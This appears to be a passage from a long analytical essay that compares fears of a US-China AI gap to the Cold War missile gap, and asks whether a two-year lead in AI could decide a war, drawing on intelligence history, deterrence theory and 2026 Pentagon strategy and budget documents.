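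These cases show that governments can misjudge a secret program by two to four years in either direction. An official who says China is two years ahead in a secret weapon, without explaining how anyone knows, may therefore be wrong by as much as the claimed lead. We can't use these cases to estimate how often claims of a gap are false, because people tend to remember the ones where the truth was surprising.

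### What produced the errors

Secrecy was behind every one of these mistakes, but it didn't always push estimates in the same direction. It led to overestimates of the Soviet missile force, and it also kept Soviet anthrax hidden.

In the missile case, analysts assumed the worst, reasoning that a lack of firm evidence of deployment didn't mean there was none. This was fair at first, when they could see so little of the country. But some officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and missiles, later argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a theory that photographs of empty fields couldn't disprove. Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, took a better approach and considered what signs a large deployment would leave. They estimated that deploying 500 missiles might take as many as 500,000 construction workers, and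 nobody had seen signs of work on that scale.

Officials also confused what the Soviets could do with what they would do. In 1959 the defense secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, said in January 1960 that there was no gap, because the intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build. Senators suspected a trick and demanded to know why the method had changed. Even the new estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high.

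Interested parties made matters worse. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile and stood to gain from a large Soviet program. In August 1958, he and Senator Stuart Symington, a critic of Eisenhower with presidential ambitions, told the head of the CIA that his staff was undercounting Soviet ICBM tests. The CIA had counted six. Lanphier knew from Convair's experience that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable, so six were too few to fit a forecast of 100 missiles within a year or two. He concluded that the CIA had missed some tests, but the CIA slowly came to accept that the forecast was wrong.

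The Army and Navy also had a financial interest, yet their low figures were the best available. A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's evidence, but it doesn't show which side is right.

Another cause was mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks and works as you do. The Air Force took American manufacturers' rule for how fast factories improve and applied it to a plant in Moscow. It also found the figure of 500 bombers plausible because American studies suggested that the Soviets would need about that many to hit what American analysts assumed were their targets. An estimate of Soviet missile accuracy published in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* relied considerably on "US analogy". Brewer's mistake about the Soviet bomb was closer to vanity. He had worked on the American bomb project and couldn't believe that anyone else was clever enough to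 do the same.

Khrushchev encouraged the belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim in a paper that June. He gained some prestige from the bluff, but it also gave the United States a reason to build the missiles that left the Soviet Union behind.

### Is AI another missile gap?

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's AI center, challenged the idea of an "AI arms race" in a podcast listed as CNAS's *Scaling Laws* (2025). Vagle's *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (2026) compares current fears to the missile gap and argues that people who expect China to win if the United States paces its AI development misread what Beijing is capable of. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* criticizes American policy for echoing the races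 to build the atomic bomb and dominate space.

Thiessen thinks the Cold War comparison shows that falling behind in AI would be more dangerous than falling behind in missiles. If the Soviets had pulled ahead in missiles, he writes, the United States could have caught up by speeding up production, but a country behind in self-improving AI might never recover. This argument addresses how harmful a gap would be, but the missile gap is a reason to check whether one exists at all.

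Thiessen's history also understates the alarm in 1960, when many American officials did not think the United States could safely fall behind and catch up later. The agencies expected the Soviets' best chance to attack to come in mid-1961, when they might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground before the United States had moved enough of its forces into protected sites. Officials feared, much as people do today, that a short lag would be ruinous, but their argument depended on a Soviet force that didn't exist.

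A better reply to Vagle is that outsiders can test AI models. No American had ever seen a Soviet ICBM up close, whereas anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K3 and test it. Testers disagree by months about how far behind it is, but they are unlikely to have overestimated it fiftyfold. However, China also has models that it hasn't released. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the real gap could therefore be "smaller or larger" than public comparisons suggest.

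This reply works for models but not for weapons. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who oversaw the CIA's estimates, drafted a note explaining what the agency knew. It was confident that it had detected nearly all successful Soviet launches, and it could work out the missile's range, type of propulsion and likely warhead weight. It had so little evidence about production and deployment that Kent would have preferred to give no numbers, but he felt he had to give some because the threat was so serious.

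Kent's agency knew the missile itself well, but the claim of a missile gap came from what the agency couldn't observe. Analysts of Chinese AI are in much the same position. They can measure how a model performs on a test, but they can't observe how many PLA units use it or how well.

It may also take longer to correct a mistake about military AI. A satellite could photograph a launch site, but it can't photograph a planning tool or show whether a drone selects its own targets or has a human pilot. The engineer Missy Cummings, whose work the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes, warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and that its rivals may then spend heavily to match something that doesn't work.

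### Scoring past claims about China's AI

In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Air Force's chief software officer, told Fox News that the United States was running out of time in the AI race. He was angry about how little priority the Pentagon gave to new technology, and the delays in the Replicator program suggest his complaint had some merit. His claim about AI itself has held up poorly, since every frontier model from 2023 to the spring of 2026 was American. He also gave no deadline, so a supporter could still say that time is running out.

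At a Pentagon symposium in February 2024, Alexandr Wang said that the best frontier models still came from the United States but that China had "very meaningfully caught up". He added that he didn't expect China to surpass America (The Washington Times, 2024).

Wang's claim that China had "caught up" was premature. If the gap on Epoch's index shrank steadily between September 2023 and January 2025, it was still about 19 points when he spoke, nearly four times the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 in 2026. The gap probably shrank less evenly than that, but his claim is still hard to defend for the best models. Wang also pointed to a Chinese open model that he considered the best of its size, and the claim makes more sense for models of that kind. He was right about the trend, since DeepSeek's R1 came out 11 months later. His prediction that China wouldn't overtake the United States has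 also held so far.

Wang had a financial interest in his warning that the United States could fall behind if it failed to build the right systems for evaluating AI. The Pentagon had just hired his company to test and evaluate AI models.

Andrew Moore, a former Google executive advising US Central Command, told the same symposium that China had outperformed the big American cloud companies in two applications of AI. He declined to name them, perhaps for good reason, so outsiders can't check whether he was right.

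People who expected China to stay well behind have made mistakes too. Kimi K3 soon made Epoch's forecast of a steady gap look too cautious, and Colin Kahl cut his estimate by at least half within a year or two.

The blogger scaling01 forecasts that a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos Preview on Epoch's index around March 2027. That forecast is more useful than most of these claims because it can be proved wrong. A claim about weapons would be equally testable if it named a type of uncrewed aircraft and the month when a Chinese squadron will first fly it, but outsiders would find the result much harder to check.

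## Would a two-year lead decide a war?

If one country does lead the other in military AI by two years, whether that lead would win it a war depends on how fast AI is improving at the time and on what that country is trying to achieve.

The most ambitious claim is that such a lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014, and Mateusz quotes his definition: an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Sinking an invasion fleet off Taiwan, or getting one ashore, would take far less, so a lead could be enough for either and still fall well short of domination.

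### How two years could be worth twenty

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in AI would let one country dominate another militarily. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve at an increasing rate until they are much smarter than any person. The first country to build such systems could run the equivalent of billions of scientists and put many of them to work on weapons. He imagines a century of military progress in less than ten years, with robot factories producing missile interceptors by the million. A rival a year or two behind would be fighting with weapons from an earlier era, as Iraq was in 1991, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

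The analogy works only if research speeds up enough to turn a short lead into the coalition's 20 or 30 years. If research runs *s* times as fast as it does today, a lead of *L* years is worth *L* × *s* years of ordinary progress. Matching the Gulf War gap would therefore take these speed-ups:

| Lead | For a 20-year gap | For a 30-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 34 times | 51 times |
| 1 year | 20 times | 30 times |
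| 2 years | 10 times | 15 times |
| 3 years | 7 times | 10 times |

If a century of progress took exactly ten years, research would be moving ten times as fast as normal. A two-year lead would then equal 20 years of normal progress, which just reaches the low end of the Gulf War range. A seven-month lead, about what the United States has in AI models, would reach it only if research moved at least 34 times as fast as normal.

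*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), uses the same tenfold rate to show how AI could affect submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, by 2040 the technology would reach a level otherwise expected around 2130. By then, the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines, which depend on being hard to find, would not yet have made its first deployment. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and decline to predict how fast AI will improve.

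### Why a fixed lag can become a growing gap

When progress accelerates, a leader pulls away even if the follower never falls another month behind. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months in both countries, and the follower is *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

**2^(*L*/*d*)**

A country with a 24-month lead would be four times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every 12 months, and 256 times as capable if it doubles every three months.

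The next table shows a leader switching from the slower pace to the faster one. The follower speeds up only 24 months later, when it reaches the level at which the leader sped up.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 times |
| 6 | 16 | 1.4 | 11 times |
| 12 | 64 | 2 | 32 times |
| 18 | 256 | 2.8 | 91 times |
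| 24 | 1,024 | 4 | 256 times |

The follower is exactly 24 months behind in every row. From month 24 on, both sides move at the faster pace, so the leader's advantage stays at 256 times. With a seven-month lead, the same switch to the faster pace would raise the leader's advantage only from 1.5 times to 5 times.

Capability here means something like the capacity to do research, so a country with 256 times the capability doesn't have 256 times the firepower. It may not even make 256 times as many discoveries, since some experiments can't be sped up.

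### What won the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's Gulf War victory to guided bombs, better sensors and other technology. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Stephen Biddle (1996) argues that technology is only part of the explanation, using detailed new records of the fighting, including a computer reconstruction of one tank battle.

The coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops in the 1991 Gulf War, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Newer tanks alone don't seem to explain such low losses. The US Marines fought mainly in tanks from the 1960s, without the thermal sights of the Army's newer ones, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, American units in the newest tanks almost always lost to a practice enemy with simulated T-72s, the Soviet-designed tanks that Iraq's best units used.

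Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes let the technology work as well in battle as it did on a test range. The Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The piles were visible from thousands of meters away and didn't stop shells. At the battle of 73 Easting, Iraqi outposts gave no warning of the American approach. Weeks of bombing had also taught crews to run for shelter when explosions began, so many tanks were probably empty when the ground attack came. An American troop with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armored vehicles destroyed 69 Iraqi armored vehicles in about 40 minutes.

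Technology still mattered a great deal. Other armies had fought as badly as Iraq's without losing so lopsidedly, because their enemies had older weapons and couldn't exploit their mistakes as fully. But if Biddle is right, even a 20-year lead is worth much less against an enemy that digs in, hides and posts lookouts.

It isn't clear that China has absorbed this. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), PLA documents on the war mention the need for better personnel, but their main lesson is about getting the armed services to fight together.

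A defender of Aschenbrenner could reply that very capable AI would supply skill as well as weapons. Pruet and colleagues describe how this might happen suddenly. A chess player who sees five moves ahead will walk into a trap that closes on the sixth, while one who sees six will avoid it. Military plans contain similar traps, such as a supply route that looks safe until several decisions later. A small improvement in planning could therefore make a large difference in battle, if commanders took the AI's advice.

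### Turning designs into weapons

A country can't use a brilliant drone swarm design in a war until someone builds the drones. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. Production requires factories and thousands of small decisions, and the armed forces then have to learn to use the new weapon, which they tend to do slowly.

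A country with a two-year lead could spend all of it waiting for its first new chip plant. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data center.

The follower has to build factories too, so these delays don't shrink the lead by themselves. But they give the follower time to copy the design, and they favor whichever country already has more suitable factories. For small drones, that country is China, which could end up ahead in drones even if the United States started with a two-year lead in designing them.

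Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove much of the delay. He also points out that some attacks don't need factories, and thinks the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's military by hacking it. Fearon accepts that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's military networks could greatly help a conventional attack, at least for a while. If both sides had this ability, he expects commanders would become more cautious because they couldn't trust their own systems to work.

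### Whether the lead would last

Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, says it took about three years to follow the first hydrogen bomb but takes only about three months to follow an AI model that a rival can distill. On that evidence, a two-year lead in models is very hard to keep. But distilling a model requires access to it, so a country that kept its best system inside its weapons laboratories would leave rivals little to copy unless they stole it.

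Sytsma built an economic model of two rival countries to find out when a lead fades and when it compounds. The model gives the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in technology, hardware and how widely it uses AI. Better technology leads to wider use, which produces data that improves the technology, and the income pays for more hardware. The follower can narrow the gap by copying the leader.

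Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions, and the outcomes fell into two groups. In one, the follower caught up, and in the other, even a modest lead grew into extreme economic dominance. Four example cases began with the same six-month head start, but their results depended on what happened afterward. The lead vanished when Sytsma assumed that AI progress had stalled, and it grew explosively when AI sped up its own development. It also grew enormously in a case where AI did not improve itself but use and improvement strongly reinforced each other.

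The size of the self-improvement effect is partly a guess. For the upper limit, Sytsma assumes that automated research would make AI software improve four times as fast, that only half of software progress matters for overall quality, and that the leader keeps only a quarter of the speed-up after rivals copy the rest. The leader's lasting bonus is therefore an eighth of the extra progress, and it would be zero if rivals copied everything. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it, so the share of simulations ending in dominance isn't the probability of dominance in the real world.

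### Nuclear weapons

Economic dominance wouldn't necessarily let one nuclear power defeat another. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a minuscule economy compared with America's or China's but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. A lead in AI would change this only if it let the leading country destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, or stop nearly everything they fired.

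Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat an enemy's nuclear forces. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones might slip across the border and sabotage missiles. Robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived.

Fearon replies that the attacker would need an enormous number of things to go right at once, in an operation nobody could rehearse. If a country has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only about a 5 percent chance of destroying them all, and on average three would survive. At 99.9 percent per warhead, the chance of destroying them all rises to 74 percent, which leaves about a one-in-four chance that at least one survives.

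That calculation treats each warhead separately, whereas a cyberattack on the command system might disable all of them together. Fearon expects such an attack to work only temporarily, and recommends isolating command systems from outside networks much more thoroughly. A worried country could also add decoys, or hide bombs on the seabed or inside its rival's territory. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

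Fearon means his argument to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence. Its weakness is that countermeasures take time. If the leader made 20 years of technological progress in two, a rival that needed five years to rebuild its nuclear forces might be too late. But the rival's existing forces would still make an attack extremely risky, and it could take measures such as keeping bombers in the air without any new technology.

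Nuclear weapons protect Beijing and Washington much better than they protect Taipei. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can beat a stronger opponent. In a limited war, both sides may be unwilling to risk their cities, so the balance of conventional forces would matter more. Fearon thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A war over Taiwan is the one a two-year lead could most plausibly decide, but winning it would fall far short of world domination.

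### The American atomic monopoly

The United States once had a four-year lead with the atomic bomb. From the summer of 1945 until August 1949, no other country had one. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning but relied on an airlift to supply the city. The United States did not force the Soviets to leave Eastern Europe or give up their own bomb project.

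One reason is that the advantage of the American atomic monopoly was smaller than it looked. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. A 1949 military study led by Air Force general Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. American leaders were also unwilling to start another world war, and they expected the monopoly to last several years longer than it did.

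Other governments might not show the same restraint, and superintelligence might be more useful than a dozen bombs were. But the monopoly shows that a government can have a weapon its rival lacks and still find no use for it that justifies the consequences. Mateusz adds that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to get the governments it wanted.

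A country may also not know that it is ahead, as the missile gap showed. With AI, a government might have to guess how good its rival's secret systems are and whether its own would work in a war. It would be reckless to risk its cities on those guesses.

### Attacking before the gap grows

A country that is behind in AI and believes Aschenbrenner's argument has a reason to attack early. He himself warns of a "big incentive" to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival pulls away for good. In Pruet and colleagues' analysis, the lagging country loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but may prefer to attack if they arrive abruptly.

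A rough formula shows how much the follower has to believe. Let *q* be the chance that the leader will achieve dominance if left alone, and *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it. If *D* is the harm of being dominated and *W* is the harm from the war that the attack would start, attacking makes sense only if

***q* × *s* × *D* > *W***

If both chances are 50 percent, domination has to be more than four times as bad as the war. In a war against a nuclear power, the attacker could lose its own cities, so very little would justify a missile strike. Sabotage is more tempting because it might not start a war.

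This is why Schneider thinks the shadow war between Israel and Iran is a better comparison. That war has included assassinations and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Fearon, points out that secret attacks are hard to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish. Attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage.

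Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Schneider that a country would launch a surprise attack only if it held three doubtful beliefs: that artificial general intelligence is a finish line, that coming second is worthless, and that it knows where and when to strike. Mueller adds that Beijing might be happy to let Americans do the pioneering work, then steal the results and use them better.

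How worried these writers are depends partly on how fast they expect AI to improve. Mueller doesn't expect artificial general intelligence before the 2030s and thinks armed forces and economies will need more than a few years to absorb it. Miles Brundage, in another essay in the collection, forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and he considers violent conflict a serious possibility.

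But leaders act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the US government after a sudden breakthrough in AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the first mover would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. A Chinese official who believes American talk of a decisive lead might reason the same way.

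Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a lead of about two years and offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. But that is also when Chinese leaders would have the most reason to attack, because they would know they were going to lose. He hopes that a promise not to interfere in China's affairs would persuade them to accept the deal instead.

Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who have both warned about losing to China, joined the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks in proposing that the great powers openly threaten to attack each other's AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues instead for mutual restraint and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and develop defenses against AI-enabled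 weapons. A tougher industry lowers *s* in the formula, so even a frightened rival has less to gain by attacking.

### What two years means at different speeds

If AI keeps improving at about its recent pace, a two-year lead in frontier models would be large but would probably not decide a major war. It would equal about 28 points on Epoch's index, more than five times the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. The lead would matter most in cyberwarfare, which requires little manufacturing. Models that usually finish a simulated cyberattack are only a few months ahead of one that usually fails. The lead would matter much less for small drones, which can't run frontier models.

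A two-year lead can matter more in a weapon that forces already use. Fearon notes that Azerbaijan's early adoption of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, though neither side in that war had nuclear weapons.

The war with Iran suggests that better models may not be enough to win a war. America's lead over Iran in AI must be far longer than two years, yet Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, judges that the United States lost. He blames outdated equipment and a shortage of drones, and believes that tens of thousands of AI-enabled drones a day could have changed the result. That is hard to prove, but it suggests that the United States needed weapons more than better AI. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and his RAND colleagues (2026) recommend using AI to support large numbers of weapons,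 deception, resilient networks and commanders who can act on their own judgment. A country with two-year-old models could do much of that too.

If AI research begins to accelerate itself, a two-year lead could be enough to overwhelm a rival's conventional forces, and nobody can rule out that such a lead would threaten its nuclear forces as well. Even then, the leader would need to control its own AI systems and build what they designed.

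The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which of these worlds we are entering. In February, Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science, though they thought the case for a substantial effect was getting stronger. In June, according to Ferguson, Anthropic feared that its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement. That warning is worth taking seriously because Anthropic can observe its own research directly, but it isn't a measurement of the effect.

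Models released by July 2026 did not show runaway acceleration in AI progress. One of them, Claude Fable 5, scored 13 points higher on Epoch's index than GPT-5 had about 11 months earlier, almost exactly the pace since 2024. AI could be doing much more of the research without changing that pace if limited computing power or slow experiments hold back overall progress. The labs' unreleased models may also be further ahead.

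A runaway should eventually show up in such scores. If the index started to rise four times as fast and Chinese models were still seven months behind, the American lead would equal 28 months of progress at today's pace, which is more than two years.

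## How the argument changes decisions in Washington and Beijing

Nobody has shown that a two-year lead in AI would decide a war between the United States and China, but officials in both countries have to plan anyway. It is often hard to tell how much the fear of falling behind affects a particular plan. Some American documents cite China's progress as the reason for their recommendations. Others mention only "adversaries" or draw lessons from a different war, so the reader has to infer the connection to China.

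### The 2021 commission

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, made the connection openly. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that the United States was underprepared and that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Eric Schmidt chaired the commission and industry insiders held many of the seats, according to Transformer's 2026 investigation, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The commission asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines.

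The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year. Even after inflation, that growth is near the top of the range that Michael Wallace associated with arms races, although the AI request is a small part of the budget. These figures use a much narrower count of AI spending than the $5 billion estimate that Scharre cited for 2020. The 2024 request was still far below the commission's goal of five times the 2021 request, which would have been $4 billion.

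The commission's influence is easier to trace in export controls. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Drawing on reporting by WIRED, Transformer traces the key work to a handful of officials, among them Jason Matheny, who had been a member of the commission. The commission had cited China, and Axios reporters who later interviewed Biden's senior advisers concluded that every move aimed to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch".

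### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

Hegseth's strategy memo of January 9, 2026 is mostly a list of orders. Besides the target of putting new models into use within 30 days of their release, it set these deadlines:

| Deadline | Order |
|---|---|
| 30 days (February 8) | Military departments, commands and agencies each pick at least three AI projects to speed up. Service chiefs and combatant commanders each name an official to bring AI into their forces. Components hand over catalogs of their data. |
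| 60 days (March 10) | Components submit plans for hiring AI specialists. |
| 90 days (April 9) | The chief digital and AI office sets benchmarks for how "objective" a model is. |
| 180 days (July 8) | The Pentagon's buyers put the "any lawful use" clause into contracts for AI services. |
| Six months (July 9) | Seven lead projects give their first demonstrations to users. |

Two of the lead projects concern fighting directly. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents to support decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about an enemy's equipment into new weapons "in hours not years". Other projects are closer to office software. GenAI.mil, for example, gives the Pentagon's three million employees access to commercial AI models.

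The memo also makes it harder for officials to say no. If they refuse the AI office's request for data, they have seven days to justify the refusal, and a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't written into law.

The Department of War memo never mentions China. It calls military AI a race and refers once to "the AI arms race", but it says "the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector fuels that race. It tells the armed forces to build on a lead it says they already have.

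Hegseth came closer to naming a rival when he launched the strategy at SpaceX's base in Texas. "We are done running a peacetime science fair", he said, while potential adversaries were "running a wartime arms race". He also complained that authoritarian regimes can copy American inventions and distill American models, according to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. That description fits China best, but the link to China is an inference.

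The memo probably does concern China, although its public text doesn't mention the country. Its classified annex may be more specific, and there were diplomatic reasons to leave China out of the public text. Trump and Xi Jinping had reached a trade deal two months earlier and planned to visit each other's countries in 2026. But because the memo gives no estimate of a rival's pace or of the American lead, measuring either could not show that its deadlines were too slow or needlessly fast.

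### The 2027 budget and the drone command

Hegseth (2026), in *Statement by Peter B. Hegseth, Secretary of War*, asked the Senate to give the Pentagon $1.5 trillion for 2027, up from about $1 trillion the year before. He listed deterring China as the second priority, after defending the homeland, and described China's "historic military buildup" as rapid and formidable. The passage on China refers to the pace of the whole buildup and does not mention AI.

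A 50 percent rise in one year would be far above what Wallace considered normal. If Congress approved it and China responded with a similar increase, the argument that total spending shows no arms race would be much weaker. But Hegseth also wanted the money for a national missile shield, ships, aircraft and munitions factories, so fear of Chinese AI can explain only part of the request.

Hegseth's April testimony is also hard to reconcile with his January memo. He told senators that the United States wanted "a balanced relationship" with China and did not seek to dominate it, but in the memo he had ordered the armed forces to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". A cautious planner in Beijing who read both would prepare for the United States to seek dominance.

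The Pentagon proposed spending $74 billion on drones and defenses against them, as part of an effort to triple spending on autonomous warfare. China's state news agency, Xinhua, repeated these figures from The Wall Street Journal in *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). The $74 billion is about 5 percent of the Pentagon's total budget request and nearly 150 times the $500 million it had sought for Replicator.

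Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. A four-star officer will lead the command, which will buy uncrewed systems and help use them. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* had earlier given one manager oversight of the Pentagon's drone and counter-drone groups.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the command's timetable, taken from a one-page memo of November 30 that Vincent obtained. The services were to get instructions on new careers in robotics by December 4. Officials are to discuss the command's powers with Congress by December 31 and send Trump a nominee to lead it by January 7, 2027, so that the command can begin operating by October 1. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress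 doesn't pass the legislation.

In *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) quotes no passage that names a rival. The command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on stopping a drone than the drone cost. Vincent reports that Hegseth explained the command by pointing to Ukraine, which he said showed the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt".

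That is a change from Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks had justified by the size of China's forces. After Replicator fell short, the Pentagon's own trouble buying drones was enough reason to reorganize. China's pace may well have influenced the new command too, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that it influenced the January strategy.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that there was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". These documents fit that remark in that Hegseth named China when he needed money from Congress, but not when he was giving orders to people who already worked for him. Three or four documents are too few to prove a habit.

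### Who makes the argument, and who gains

Technology companies have used the China argument for almost a decade, both to seek government money and to oppose restrictions. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was testifying to senators because of a scandal over his company's handling of personal data when he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.

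Later campaigns targeted particular laws. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race, and the group's chief executive used the argument against state AI laws in general. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that has raised over $100 million. The fund opposes, among other things, any policy that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

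Some of the people making the argument have benefited from military contracts. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million while their chief executives were urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale AI's Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that began "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's main AI appointees, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Elon Musk hosted the speech in which Hegseth launched the January strategy and announced that the Pentagon would adopt Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI. Musk and Anduril's co-founder Palmer Luckey are now helping to direct Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare.

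This shows that companies pushed the argument and that many gained from the policies they wanted, but not that the argument won them the contracts. Palantir's software might have sold just as well on its merits, especially once American forces had used Maven in a war. Transformer itself acknowledges that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns.

People who stand to gain from a claim can still be right. In the missile-gap dispute, the Army and Navy had money at stake and came closest to the truth. Such claims are worth checking, and the ones here hold up unevenly. The official didn't believe Altman's specific claim about a secret project. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, which may be true or badly wrong depending on what counts as AI spending. Zuckerberg called Chinese technology companies a real competitive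 threat, and they have since come within months of the best American models, but that doesn't show that limits on facial recognition would have helped those companies.

A better reason for suspicion is that people who agree that China is a threat recommend opposite policies. Anthropic says that beating China requires tighter controls on chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Each company's advice suits its business. David Sacks, as the White House's AI czar, argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. They can't all be right about how to beat China, so agreeing that it is a threat settles very little about what to do.

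Transformer also has a stake in this, which it discloses. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation has close links with Anthropic and has also funded RAND and CSET, the Georgetown research center, both of which appear to have shaped Biden's policy toward China. Transformer's investigation criticizes the ideas of people with the same funder, which is somewhat reassuring about its independence.

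### How Chinese military writers see American AI

Chinese specialists have made much the same argument about the United States. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, examined 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022. Most of the writers worked for military institutes, universities or companies. They overwhelmingly wanted China to act urgently and were more concerned with catching up than with overtaking the United States. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined.

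In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. That year, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University wrote that China could catch up in mechanized warfare by buying better equipment, and could gradually catch up in "informatized" warfare, which depends on networks and data. Hu thought the next stage, "intelligentized" warfare, would be different because it would depend on AI. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," Hu wrote, because a war might not leave enough time. Chris Brose of Anduril later said almost the same thing about America.

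The PLA now sees intelligentized warfare as the future of war. The idea had official support by July 2017, when China's national AI plan called for AI to assist command decisions, war-gaming and defense equipment. The plan also made cooperation between the military and civilian industry one of its six main tasks.

Some people who make this argument in China also have a stake in it. Wang Li, who wrote in 2017 that "China urgently needs to catch up" in military AI, worked for China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes military electronics.

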